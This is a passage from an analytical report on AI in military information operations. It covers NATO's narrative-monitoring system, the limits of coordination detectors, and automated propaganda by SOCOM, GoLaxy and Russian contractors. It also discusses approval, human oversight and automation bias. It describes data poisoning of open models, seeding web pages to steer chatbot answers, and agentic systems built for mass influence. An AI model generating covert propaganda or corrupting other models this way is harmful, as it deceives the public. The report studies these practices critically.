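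It is harder to tell whether NATO imitated the other two. NATO writers cite Russian and Chinese practice as a reason to act, which shows that NATO is reacting to it but not necessarily copying it. The three layers in NATO's Info Ops doctrine (physical, informational and cognitive) closely resemble the PLA's domains, but both could come from the same American writing. If so, NATO is treating an idea that China took from the United States as evidence of a Chinese threat. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) treats the whole field as the latest stage of wartime propaganda and Cold War psychological operations. NATO's Chief Scientist and Chinese scholars both quote Sun Tzu, but this doesn't show whether one side influenced the other, because almost everyone who writes about strategy quotes him.

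Drafts and working papers from the team that wrote NATO's Concept would show which foreign texts the team had read, and when. A change in who has to approve an operation, or a NATO text that allowed commanders to address foreign civilians under a false name, would be better evidence that the rules are converging.

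## How do commands use AI to monitor narratives?

Military headquarters use AI to collect public posts and news reports, translate them, group those that tell the same story, and estimate the authors' opinions. Some software also searches for accounts that act together and estimates which stories will spread. Analysts check the results and report to the commander's staff. The software sorts large amounts of text well, but is much less reliable at identifying which side an author supports or which accounts belong to a campaign.

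### NATO's Information Environment Assessment Capability

The best documented example is NATO's Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC), which combines analysts, procedures and software. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023) dates its first working version to June 2019. In *Request for Information RFI-ACT-SACT-21-129* (2021), the command asked companies and universities how to build a single platform to collect and analyse data, predict developments and display the results.

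In 2022, NATO did much of its narrative monitoring by hand. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC)* (2022), a set of answers to suppliers' questions, analysts collected posts with Brandwatch, a commercial tool for tracking what people say about brands, and then assessed them manually. They usually tracked topics by the day. The new system NATO was seeking had to serve at least 25 users and be able to grow.

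According to the same answers, NATO sorts messages by sender. "Own" communications come from NATO and allied officials, "earned" communications from third parties, and "hostile" communications from adversaries. Criticism of NATO by the French president therefore counts as own communication, while Russian praise of NATO counts as hostile. This helps keep ordinary criticism out of the hostile category, but it only works if analysts know who the sender is, which is usually what they are trying to find out when an account is anonymous.

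The 2023 plan called for 48 new civilian posts and 18 reclassified military ones, because few member countries have soldiers trained in data science. In December 2024 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's technology, announced a tender for an online data service worth about €11.7 million, to run from 2026 to 2028. NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Service* (2024) lists what the supplier must provide, including access to social media and press data, topic grouping, sentiment analysis, manipulation detection, and warnings.

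Brandwatch (2026) announced in February that NCIA had chosen a consortium it leads with Blackbird.AI, a company that sells "narrative intelligence". The other members are Osavul, Converseon and Trajaan, which analyses internet searches. The announcement doesn't name the tender, but the service it describes closely matches the one NCIA wanted. Brandwatch promises secure AI tools that combine media monitoring, sentiment analysis and trend detection, and a NATO official quoted in the announcement says they significantly improve the alliance's ability to produce insights. These claims come from a press release that gives no error rates or list of languages.

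NCIA is buying a separate platform on which analysts will label data, write reports, assign tasks and share warnings. NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Platform* (2026) estimates the cost at €5 million. The AI functions will run only on NATO's unclassified network. Users of the classified and partner-country networks will be able to coordinate and share reports there, but not run the AI analysis. NCIA planned to award the contract on 30 November 2026, and its public notice doesn't name a winner. The public documents also don't specify which AI models NATO will use, how often analysts reject the software's conclusions, or what accuracy the suppliers must achieve.

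### From raw posts to a narrative

Suppose a rumour says that a NATO fuel convoy has polluted a town's water. The system first collects posts and articles that mention the convoy, the town or the water supply, and archives the date, text, account and number of shares for each.

The archive will have gaps, because people may spread the rumour in private chats that the software can't lawfully read, and platforms can cut off access to public posts. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended most free access to its data, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. This helps to explain why NATO wants a supplier that will keep negotiating access, with scraping (automated copying from web pages) as a fallback. If the number of posts suddenly falls, analysts need to check whether people have lost interest or a platform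 has cut off access.

The next step is translation into English or French. In 2022 NATO Allied Command Transformation wanted translations to be at least as accurate as Google Translate's and also to catch nuances, which is quite a different standard. A resident who writes "Thank you, NATO, for the delicious water" is probably being sarcastic, and a fluent literal translation would make the post look friendly. Analysts need to see the original beside the translation, and someone on the team needs to know the language.

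The software then removes duplicates, so that 400 copies of one news agency report become a single record with a count of 400. If it misses copies, one report can look like 400 independent reports. If it merges too much, a post saying the water is safe may disappear into a group of nearly identical posts saying it isn't. The system also has to keep the time and author of each copy, because analysts use them later to look for coordination.

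To group posts that make the same point in different words, a model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin et al., 2024) describes how software can combine the closest texts into clusters, discard those without an argument or a factual claim, and show analysts any cluster above a chosen size as a possible narrative. A language model can then summarise the cluster.

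A rumour and its denial often end up in the same cluster because they are about the same thing. A summary can then give this mixed cluster one clear message that few of the people posting intended. Reading a random sample of the posts is a simple way to catch this. The minimum cluster size also hides new stories, which an early warning system most needs to find.

### Stance and emotion

Sentiment analysis usually labels a text positive, negative or neutral. These labels reveal little about whose side the author is on, since a supporter of Ukraine who writes about a bombed hospital will use negative language. Analysts need to know the author's stance, which is whether the author supports or opposes a particular person, organisation or claim.

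Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score about 1,500 news articles that mentioned Latvia, using a scale for each side from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Some of the averages look wrong. The Russian state broadcaster RT averaged −0.5 towards Russia, while The Insider, an investigative outlet critical of the Kremlin, averaged the maximum of 1. Some of these averages may rest on very few articles, but the model may also have confused what an article reported with what its author believed.

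In another test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave the same Latvian article to GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 100 times each. Both models' scores varied widely, and GPT-3.5 also gave scores for NATO and Ukraine where GPT-4 gave none. Newer models have long replaced both, so the results are a poor guide to what NATO's suppliers can do now. A headquarters can still use the method to test a model by running the same text many times in each language it monitors. It can then compare the scores with those of native speakers, which is necessary because even a consistent model can make the same mistake every time.

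An adversary could also try to mislead the model. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) warn in *The NextGen Information Environment* of adversaries planting false data to corrupt the training of open-source Western models. They offer this as expert judgement about a growing threat and do not show that anyone has corrupted a NATO tool.

### Which accounts are acting together?

Accounts can coordinate without being deceptive. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for operations that depend on fake accounts, while researchers use "coordinated behaviour" for any suspiciously similar activity, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) explains. For example, activists who agree to post about polluted water at noon are coordinated but authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025)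 reports that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmful from harmless.

Most coordination detectors link accounts that do similar things at similar times, such as sharing the same web page, and flag groups with unusually many links. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested this approach on 26 known operations and seven kinds of action. Their methods found unusually dense groups in almost every dataset, even where those groups had little to do with the operation, so a dense group is weak evidence of a campaign.

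They scored the detectors with F1, a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the operation, with recall, the share of the operation's accounts that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers' best method reached a median F1 of 0.62 using data on who reposted the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 earlier methods. A score of 0.62 could mean that 62% of the flags were correct and that the method found 62% of the operation. When the researchers combined all seven kinds of action, median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they modelled chance.

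The model of chance matters because ordinary people also act at the same time, as when they wake up at similar hours or react to the same breaking news. The software will flag a lot of innocent activity if it ignores this, but it may miss a real campaign if it treats every burst of shared interest as normal. Earlier studies had suggested that different states coordinated their operations on Twitter, but *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), by Pantè and colleagues, shows that the statistical evidence for this disappeared once ordinary accounts were included for comparison.

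A headquarters would probably get worse results than Iannucci and colleagues did. They gave their best method the number of accounts to look for, which a real analyst wouldn't know, and their data contained only a sample of ordinary accounts. The operations in the data had also already been caught, and may be easier to detect than those that haven't been.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this last problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025, and added fictional AI-written campaigns to the data without posting anything online. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts each failed when a campaign lacked that feature. A detector that compares meanings found every campaign that posted often, including those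 that mixed English and Russian.

It did much worse with quieter campaigns that made vaguer claims. In one test, it ranked a random campaign channel above a random ordinary channel 94% of the time, but on average only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Some ordinary channels repeat the same sources so closely that they look more coordinated than a careful campaign does.

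The mistakes also affected some political groups more than others. To catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of ordinary channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the war of June 2025, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but an analyst who trusted either detector could mistake a community's habits for a hostile operation.

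The good result for English and Russian may not hold for other languages. The researchers left out Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, although much of the Telegram discussion was in those languages. Large Israeli outlets mostly publish in Hebrew on Telegram, so Israeli channels supplied only 5% of the messages about the conflict. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also warn that language models work less well in languages with little support. NATO would need separate tests for each language in which it expects warnings.

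### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a headquarters monitors 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to a coordinated campaign. Its detector catches 90% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not coordinated | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

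Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, about 8%, belong to the campaign. Ordinary accounts outnumber campaign accounts 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces 9,990 false alarms. On a test set with 1,000 accounts of each kind, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that about 99% of its flags were right.

The total number of flags is almost useless as a measure of the threat. The detector would flag 10,000 accounts even with no campaign, and the campaign adds only 890. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because a football final caused a surge in posts, the increase would add about as many flags as the campaign does.

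A staff should treat the list as a set of leads. Analysts can check a random sample by hand to estimate how many flags are right, then look for a different kind of evidence, such as the accounts' histories or information from the platform. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 810 coordinated accounts and 100 others, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, the two checks will often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag devoted fans who post at similar times and use similar words.

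Narrowing the search first also helps. Iannucci and colleagues show that a standard method can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* only if the group's signal is above √*n*/(*k* − 1). The signal is zero for accounts that act independently and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance. Among a million accounts, the threshold is about 1 for a group of 1,000 and about 10 for a group of 100. If analysts first narrow the million to the 10,000 accounts that discuss the convoy, the threshold for a group of 100 falls to about 1. The formula assumes that the software can compare every pair of accounts and that the pairs are independent, so real thresholds will differ. It also covers only detecting that a group exists, and identifying its members is at least as hard.

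Until analysts have done this work, the staff shouldn't publish the names, ask a platform to remove the accounts or pass the list to officers who select targets. Even a confirmed group may have no link to a foreign state, and identifying its sponsor requires separate evidence.

### Forecasts and the commander's briefing

A forecast estimates which stories will grow, where and how soon. NATO has wanted predictive analytics since 2021 but has not published results showing how well they work. A fair test would record each forecast in advance and compare it with a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will look like today.

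The Telegram researchers' simulation shows some of the difficulty. AI agents imitated real channels and reacted to real news headlines. Their daily activity followed the real pattern better than statistical baselines did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.64, even during a war that the researchers had left out of the data used to build the simulation. But the agents underestimated the size of the reaction, and they needed each day's headlines, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also found that the agents wrote so much alike that every detector failed among them. Real monitoring may become harder for the same reason if more ordinary users let AI write their posts.

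The results then go to the staff. Under NATO doctrine, a dedicated team within Info Ops runs the assessment. A working group uses it to compare audience behaviour with a baseline the command has approved, and adds the result to the commander's wider assessment of the operation. Doubts can easily get lost along the way, and "a cluster of accounts, most of which are probably innocent" may become "a hostile network" on a briefing slide. Each warning should therefore state how many flags analysts checked, how many were right, and which languages and platforms the data leave out.

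NATO's political headquarters has a similar process. In *The fight against information threats at NATO*, an interview published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, Marie-Doha Besancenot, NATO's head of public diplomacy, describes a task force of about ten people that meets every week. Its tools scan social media and 110 million websites a day, though this figure doesn't measure their accuracy. Colleagues from intelligence and the crisis centre help check whether a surge of posts coincides with a cyberattack or a physical incident. NATO may ignore a hostile story that stays among conspiracy theorists, but may reply if more moderate groups take it up.

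This is a sensible rule because a public denial can bring a minor rumour to a much larger audience. The interview also shows the value of older methods. Opinion polls revealed a worsening view of NATO among some Bulgarians, and NATO responded with a television documentary that could reach older people. NCIA is now arranging further surveys and interviews across all member countries, according to its *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Audience Research* (2026).

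In the convoy case, the staff should also send someone to test the water. Monitoring software can show that a complaint is spreading and that hostile accounts are sharing it, but the complaint may still be true.

### American, Russian and Chinese systems

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched the Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) research programme in 2020. It was meant to help analysts detect and follow foreign influence campaigns across languages and platforms, and to show how confident they could be in each finding. Researchers would look for signs of influence in individual messages, sort the people who responded into groups based on their values and concerns, and connect related messages into a model of the whole campaign.

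Stating a level of confidence would improve on a list of flags, but only if the numbers are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the campaigns a tool rates as 80% likely are real. This is hard to test because investigators rarely learn whether a suspected campaign was real. DARPA's goals are not evidence that a headquarters can rely on the resulting tools.

Public evidence about Russian monitoring comes mostly from civilian agencies. In 2023 the media regulator Roskomnadzor introduced Oculus, a system that searches online images and videos for material banned in Russia. Because Oculus is a domestic censorship tool, it provides little evidence of what Russian commanders use to monitor foreign audiences.

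More is known about what Chinese institutions have tried to buy. In 2021 the *Washington Post* examined bidding documents and contracts for systems that collect data from Western social media, including one for state media that would build a database of foreign journalists and academics. The PLA's later requests for software to map online communities, and GoLaxy's leaked files on American politicians, suggest that this interest has continued. These sources don't show how accurate the systems are. Chinese analysts face the same statistical problem as NATO's, and they may find it harder to report that a suspected foreign plot is only a complaint from the public.

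## How far is message production automated, and who approves it?

Software already does much of the work of producing propaganda. Influence operators use language models to rewrite and translate news articles and to draft reports for their superiors, and they use video models to fake scenes from the front. There is no public evidence that a military command runs the whole process without people, though US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has asked industry for a system that would come close. American and NATO policies make people responsible for what AI does, but their published principles do not require anyone to read each message before it goes out.

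### Five steps, and how much of each a machine does

Military communicators work in a cycle. If a commander again wants civilian drivers to keep off a convoy route, the team first chooses an audience, perhaps commuters from three villages. It drafts a message that gives a reason and another route, adapts it for local languages and radio, and chooses when to release it through channels the drivers use. Then it measures the traffic, and if drivers still take the road, the team repeats the cycle.

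| Step | Documented use of automation | Only sought, planned or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Russian contractors use AI to find each country's most sensitive issues | Psychological profiles of individuals; simulated audiences |
| Drafting | Models rewrite news articles with a political slant and put soldiers into real footage | Teams of AI agents that answer critics in real time |
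| Adapting | Operators translate and edit with ChatGPT | A different message for each person |
| Releasing | Bots repost, and networks of websites publish in bulk | Software that decides for itself what to publish |
| Measuring | Operators use ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors | A system that revises its next message from the results |

Most of the documented uses are Russian and civilian. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings on a group that targeted Latin America from Russia. The group used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to prepare reports for its bosses, but it still needed people to impersonate officials and trick schools into holding events. The Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin's AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes CopyCop, a network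 of dozens of imitation news sites whose operators copy real articles and have a model rewrite them with a new slant.

The same commentary reports more than 20,000 posts in 48 hours on the 97 websites of another network, Pravda. That is about four posts per site every hour, day and night, which suggests automated publishing but doesn't show that a model wrote or chose the posts.

Release is the step that matters most for control, because a bad draft harms nobody until a person or a program publishes it.

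### What Special Operations Command asked for

SOCOM trains and equips American special operations forces, including PsyOps soldiers. Its headquarters staff includes a Joint MISO Web Center, according to a briefing for SOF Week, an industry conference. If SOCOM buys a system for producing messages, that system would be very closely linked to a military command.

*U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025) revealed that SOCOM wanted agentic systems, or several language models with specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The request appeared in a document listing technology the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM argued that the information environment moves too fast for military personnel to engage an online audience adequately. The software would read what people were posting, reply in line with the operation's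 objectives, and produce material that other messages could cite. SOCOM also wanted to simulate people and societies so that planners could test messages on them first.

This covers every step in the cycle. The request also includes arguing with individual critics, which differs from writing leaflets faster because each reply depends on what the critic has just written, whereas a leaflet is finished before anyone approves it.

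The command had shown an interest in synthetic media in an earlier announcement, which The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), published by the Joint Special Operations University in November, urges special operations forces to write AI tools, including deepfake counter-messaging, into their doctrine. This implies that the doctrine does not yet provide for such tools.

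SOCOM's actions since then have been less dramatic. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* (2025) reports that SOCOM invited companies to demonstrate agentic AI at a Florida range in April 2026. SOCOM named software development, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, decision support, and mission planning and execution as possible uses. It did not name influence operations, although mission execution is broad enough to include them.

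In October 2026 SOCOM agreed to pay up to $7.5 million for a prototype of Omega, which generates and repairs plans for joint campaigns but does not write posts. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that Omega relies mostly on small specialised models and gives outside language models a narrow role. SOCOM has also funded early research at Aptima, an American company, on software that tracks how narratives change and how audiences respond to them. This software belongs to the measuring step.

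No contract award for the influence system itself seems to have become public, though a classified one could exist. Public records show a detailed description of the desired system and some purchases of related technology, but no proven use. The US military ran fake accounts in the Philippines in 2020 without such a system.

### What GoLaxy says it can do

Goldstein and Benson released the Chinese company GoLaxy's own files in *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University. GoLaxy makes the "Smart Propaganda System" described in the first section. The Online Citizen reports in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) that the archive runs to 399 pages and that GoLaxy grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute.

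GoLaxy publicly offers to gather data and analyse opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In the leaked papers, it claims it can also change opinion and target individual social media users, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to the researchers' discussion on Lawfare, the system is supposed to collect millions of data points a day, build psychological profiles, and generate personas (invented people with consistent identities) to carry the messages. Thomson reports that GoLaxy also claims it can already follow political events, target people in real time, create high-quality content and counterattack quickly.

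If all of this worked, GoLaxy would have automated most of the cycle. But companies have an incentive to describe planned features as finished ones. "Real time" could mean that software publishes automatically, or that an employee clicks to publish when prompted. GoLaxy also told the *Times* that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling system. This denial is about as trustworthy as the sales claims, because the company benefits from both.

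Evidence that the system has been used is patchy. The Vanderbilt researchers concluded from the papers that GoLaxy had run operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. There is evidence that it collected data on American targets, but Firstpost reported that no direct campaign against them had been observed. Proof that the automation works would have to come from outside the company, for example from a platform that had traced accounts to the system and found them posting without operators.

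The link to a military command is also uncertain. Defense One (2025) reports that the researchers believe GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. It also reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. Benson told The Record that the company claims to serve China's national security interests. Private firms often do this sort of work. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes a hybrid system in which Chinese companies supply the tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda because the party and state could not manage online debate alone. Such a firm may well sell to the army, the police and the Propaganda Department, so its customer list is not enough to identify who ordered a particular campaign.

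Better evidence of how Chinese operators use AI comes from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user tried to draft a status report that mentioned 300 operators in a single province and similar teams elsewhere. The teams ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines to generate content and to monitor and profile targets. In this account, AI assists a large workforce that seems to belong to the police.

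### Russia's contractors and soldiers

Internal documents from the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Kremlin contractor behind many imitation Western news sites, have leaked several times, so researchers can compare some of its plans with what it built.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examined 73 files from May 2023 to April 2026. In its January 2026 plan for Germany, the agency recorded 200,000 web pages as already created and set monthly targets of 100 edited articles aimed at search engines and six AI platforms to "train" with those articles. For Armenia, it proposed a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes added to a politician's page, and expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

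The reporters confirmed the existence of 42 websites shown in screenshots of the agency's publishing software. They also found three copied encyclopedias for Armenia, which the hosting company had recently suspended. They could not check the German figure because the plan did not name the sites. A program can easily copy 200,000 pages. A small office could edit 100 articles a month by hand, or about three a day.

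"Training" an AI platform here probably means publishing pages that chatbots will find when they search the web. One study cited in the Carnegie commentary suggests this seldom works. Of 416 chatbot answers, 8% linked to Pravda sites, but only 1% used such a link to support a false claim.

People still do much of the agency's work. In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, Lyndell (2026) uses hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration to describe a team of hundreds, including Foreign Ministry staff. They write stories in several languages, make deepfakes, and use AI to find each country's most sensitive issues. In June 2024, a manager told an operative to "come up with something" about the Paris Olympics.

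The measuring step served the agency as much as the Kremlin. Staff kept a folder of press coverage for the presidential administration, including American politicians' remarks about a yacht that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought. They also included articles debunking the story, as further proof of its reach. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 earlier leaked documents and found that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used countermeasures against the campaign to strengthen its own position. Automating such reports would give officials more numbers without making those numbers more accurate.

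The SDA answers to the Kremlin's civilian staff. The closest known link between a Russian military service and a text-generating system is another organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The US Treasury said that the centre had the backing of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, maintained at least 100 fake news sites and ran a server with generative models. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports leaked data showing that the centre paid John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow whom researchers link to CopyCop. The leak supports the Treasury's account of the centre as a sponsor, but the Treasury's statement is still the only evidence of the GRU's involvement.

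The most direct evidence of military use comes from Russian soldiers and has little to do with the SDA. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) examined videos of troops raising flags in places that Russia had not captured. ISW counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos from June to August 2026, and commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. In one video, the flag merged with a roof. The makers usually added soldiers to real footage of a village, so matching the buildings to a map would confirm the location but not that the soldiers had been there.

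At least 10 regiments and brigades featured in the footage. The 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two of the suspected videos on its official Telegram channel. The videos that ISW could trace were made with ordinary commercial software, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance.

ISW calls the practice a grassroots effort by military bloggers and some units, but also part of a deliberate campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. The evidence better supports the grassroots description. Some units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met a deadline, and a Russian source claimed that a regimental commander lost his post after his unit published such a video. If he was removed because of the video, his superiors probably did not order it. The senior command still benefits when the other videos circulate, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed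 the capture of at least one village that appeared in them.

### How a PsyOps product gets approved

The 2014 American joint doctrine *Military Information Support Operations* sets out seven phases: planning, audience analysis, series development, product design, approval, production and distribution, and evaluation. A series is the full set of messages and acts meant to change one behaviour in one audience. The radio script, the road sign and a visit to the village council would form one series for the convoy.

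The Pentagon's leadership first approves a programme, which sets the objectives, themes and audiences. The combatant commander then normally approves the products within that programme, and may delegate this to a task force commander or, within limits, further down. Before a draft reaches the approver, intelligence officers, lawyers and public affairs staff check it, and the team may test it on a few people who resemble the audience. American diplomats in the country may also have a say.

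NATO's procedure is similar. Once the North Atlantic Council has approved an audience, the force commander approves the products and can delegate approval of routine ones. Each member government can restrict what its own troops do.

Delegation makes approval faster, but it can also remove the person most likely to object. Reuters found that Defence Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order in 2019 that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia. At least six senior diplomats responsible for the region opposed the campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, but they had lost their veto and the military went ahead. The diplomats turned out to be right. A slow procedure does not guarantee a good decision either, since people approved those messages at human speed.

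Russian contractors also wait for approval. In July 2024 Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official who dealt with the SDA's funding and approvals, wrote in a chat, "We're still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", probably meaning Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. Baker and Bengani do not report what the applications were for, so it is unclear whether Kiriyenko approved stories, projects or budgets. The message suggests that even an authoritarian government with few legal restraints can have an approval queue.

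Automated drafting makes such queues much longer. If a system drafts 2,000 messages a day and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, the checking would take 100 hours a day, or more than 12 officers working eight-hour shifts without a break. A commander can hire those officers, slow the machine down, or let people approve something larger than a single message. SOCOM wants real-time replies, which leaves only the third option, because a reply that spent an hour in a queue and three minutes being checked would no longer be in real time.

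### What "human oversight" requires

SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the command develops and uses all its AI under the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework, which requires "human oversight and decision-making". The framework's principles don't require a person to approve each message. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call on personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI. They also require that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An officer who approves a month-long campaign and can shut the system off could reasonably claim to satisfy them.

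NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use are similar. They require lawfulness, clear human responsibility, and systems that people can understand, trace and shut down. They do not specify what a person must approve or when.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. These terms would give a model company that objects to covert propaganda less power to forbid it by contract, so restraint would have to come from the law and the Pentagon's own procedures.

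Rules on autonomous weapons do not cover automated messaging. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that picks an audience and sends it a message fits this definition only metaphorically, and the directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. If an Info Ops officer recommended an air strike for its effect on morale, the directive would apply to an autonomous weapon that carried out the strike, but not to the broadcast that followed.

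SOCOM made a similar distinction in its call for agentic AI. In some cases, it ruled out systems that keep learning during use because they might develop undesired behaviour, and it gave physical strikes as the example. It did not mention messages, but a system that learns from clicks has the same problem, since it may produce more frightening or false posts if those attract the most attention.

### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

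Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine's suggestion, or of missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, its users caught it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, although the other instruments showed it was wrong.

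Real staffs have made similar mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. In a 2012 review of medical studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong computer advice made clinicians 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision.

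The effect is not universal. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. One of the experiments involved 1,345 civil servants. This is a narrower test than Skitka's, because people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make reviewers worse if it gave them confidence without much understanding.

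None of these studies examined officers approving AI-written propaganda, where errors are probably harder to catch. A pilot can check a second gauge and a doctor may see the patient again, but a reviewer given a fluent Tagalog post and an English translation from the same model has nothing independent to compare it with. A mistake may also have no visible effect, because an insulted audience can simply stop listening.

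It may help to make reviewers do some work before they see the machine's draft, such as writing down who the audience is and what could go wrong. Supervisors could also slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Both measures take time, and the software was bought to save time.

### A message, a template or a campaign

A commander who cannot have every message checked can instead approve templates or a whole campaign. Suppose again that software produces 2,000 messages a day, now from 20 templates, and that 20 messages contain a serious error. Half of those errors come from the templates, and half arise when the software fills in or translates a template. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors visible in what they review, and spend three minutes on each message or 30 minutes on each template.

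| What a person approves | Staff time per day | Bad messages released per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | 100 hours | 4 |
| Each template | 10 hours | 12 |
| The campaign as a whole | Almost none after the first day | 20 |

Checking each message is clearly the safest option on these figures, but only if reviewers stay careful. If tiredness and deference cut the share of bad messages they catch from 80% to 40%, 12 get through. Careful template review lets through the same number in a tenth of the time.

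Sampling can make template approval safer. An officer who spends five hours reading 100 of the day's messages, chosen at random, has about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 bad ones that template review lets through. The sample will miss most of them, but daily sampling will probably alert a commander to the problem within a few days, which helps if the commander can stop the system and correct what it has already published.

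American doctrine already lets approvers review a series of messages, a unit smaller than a campaign, together with its audience and objective. This works when people write the messages, because the approver sees all of them. If a model generates new versions after approval, the approver has agreed to a description of those versions without seeing them.

The right level of approval depends mostly on the message. Approving a template and sampling the output is enough for a road warning under the force's own name, where only the place and time change. An accusation against a named person or a claim about medicine needs a human reader each time, because a single error can do lasting damage. Automated replies to strangers are the hardest case. They have no fixed template, so a commander who allows them has approved a campaign rather than individual messages, even if the procedure uses another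 term.

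## Does automated influence change what people think or do?

A conversation with an AI model can change a person's political opinions. In large experiments, the change is often around 10 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation, though most of it fades within months. Researchers pay the participants in these experiments. The effect seems much smaller in ordinary life, where people choose what to read, and there is little evidence that fake accounts or imitation news sites change many minds.

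### Output, reach, opinion and behaviour

Accounts of influence operations often group four things under "impact". Output is the amount of material an operation publishes, and reach is the number of people who see that material. An operation changes opinion if those people come to believe something they otherwise wouldn't have, and it changes behaviour if they act differently. Measuring either change requires comparing them with similar people who did not see the material.

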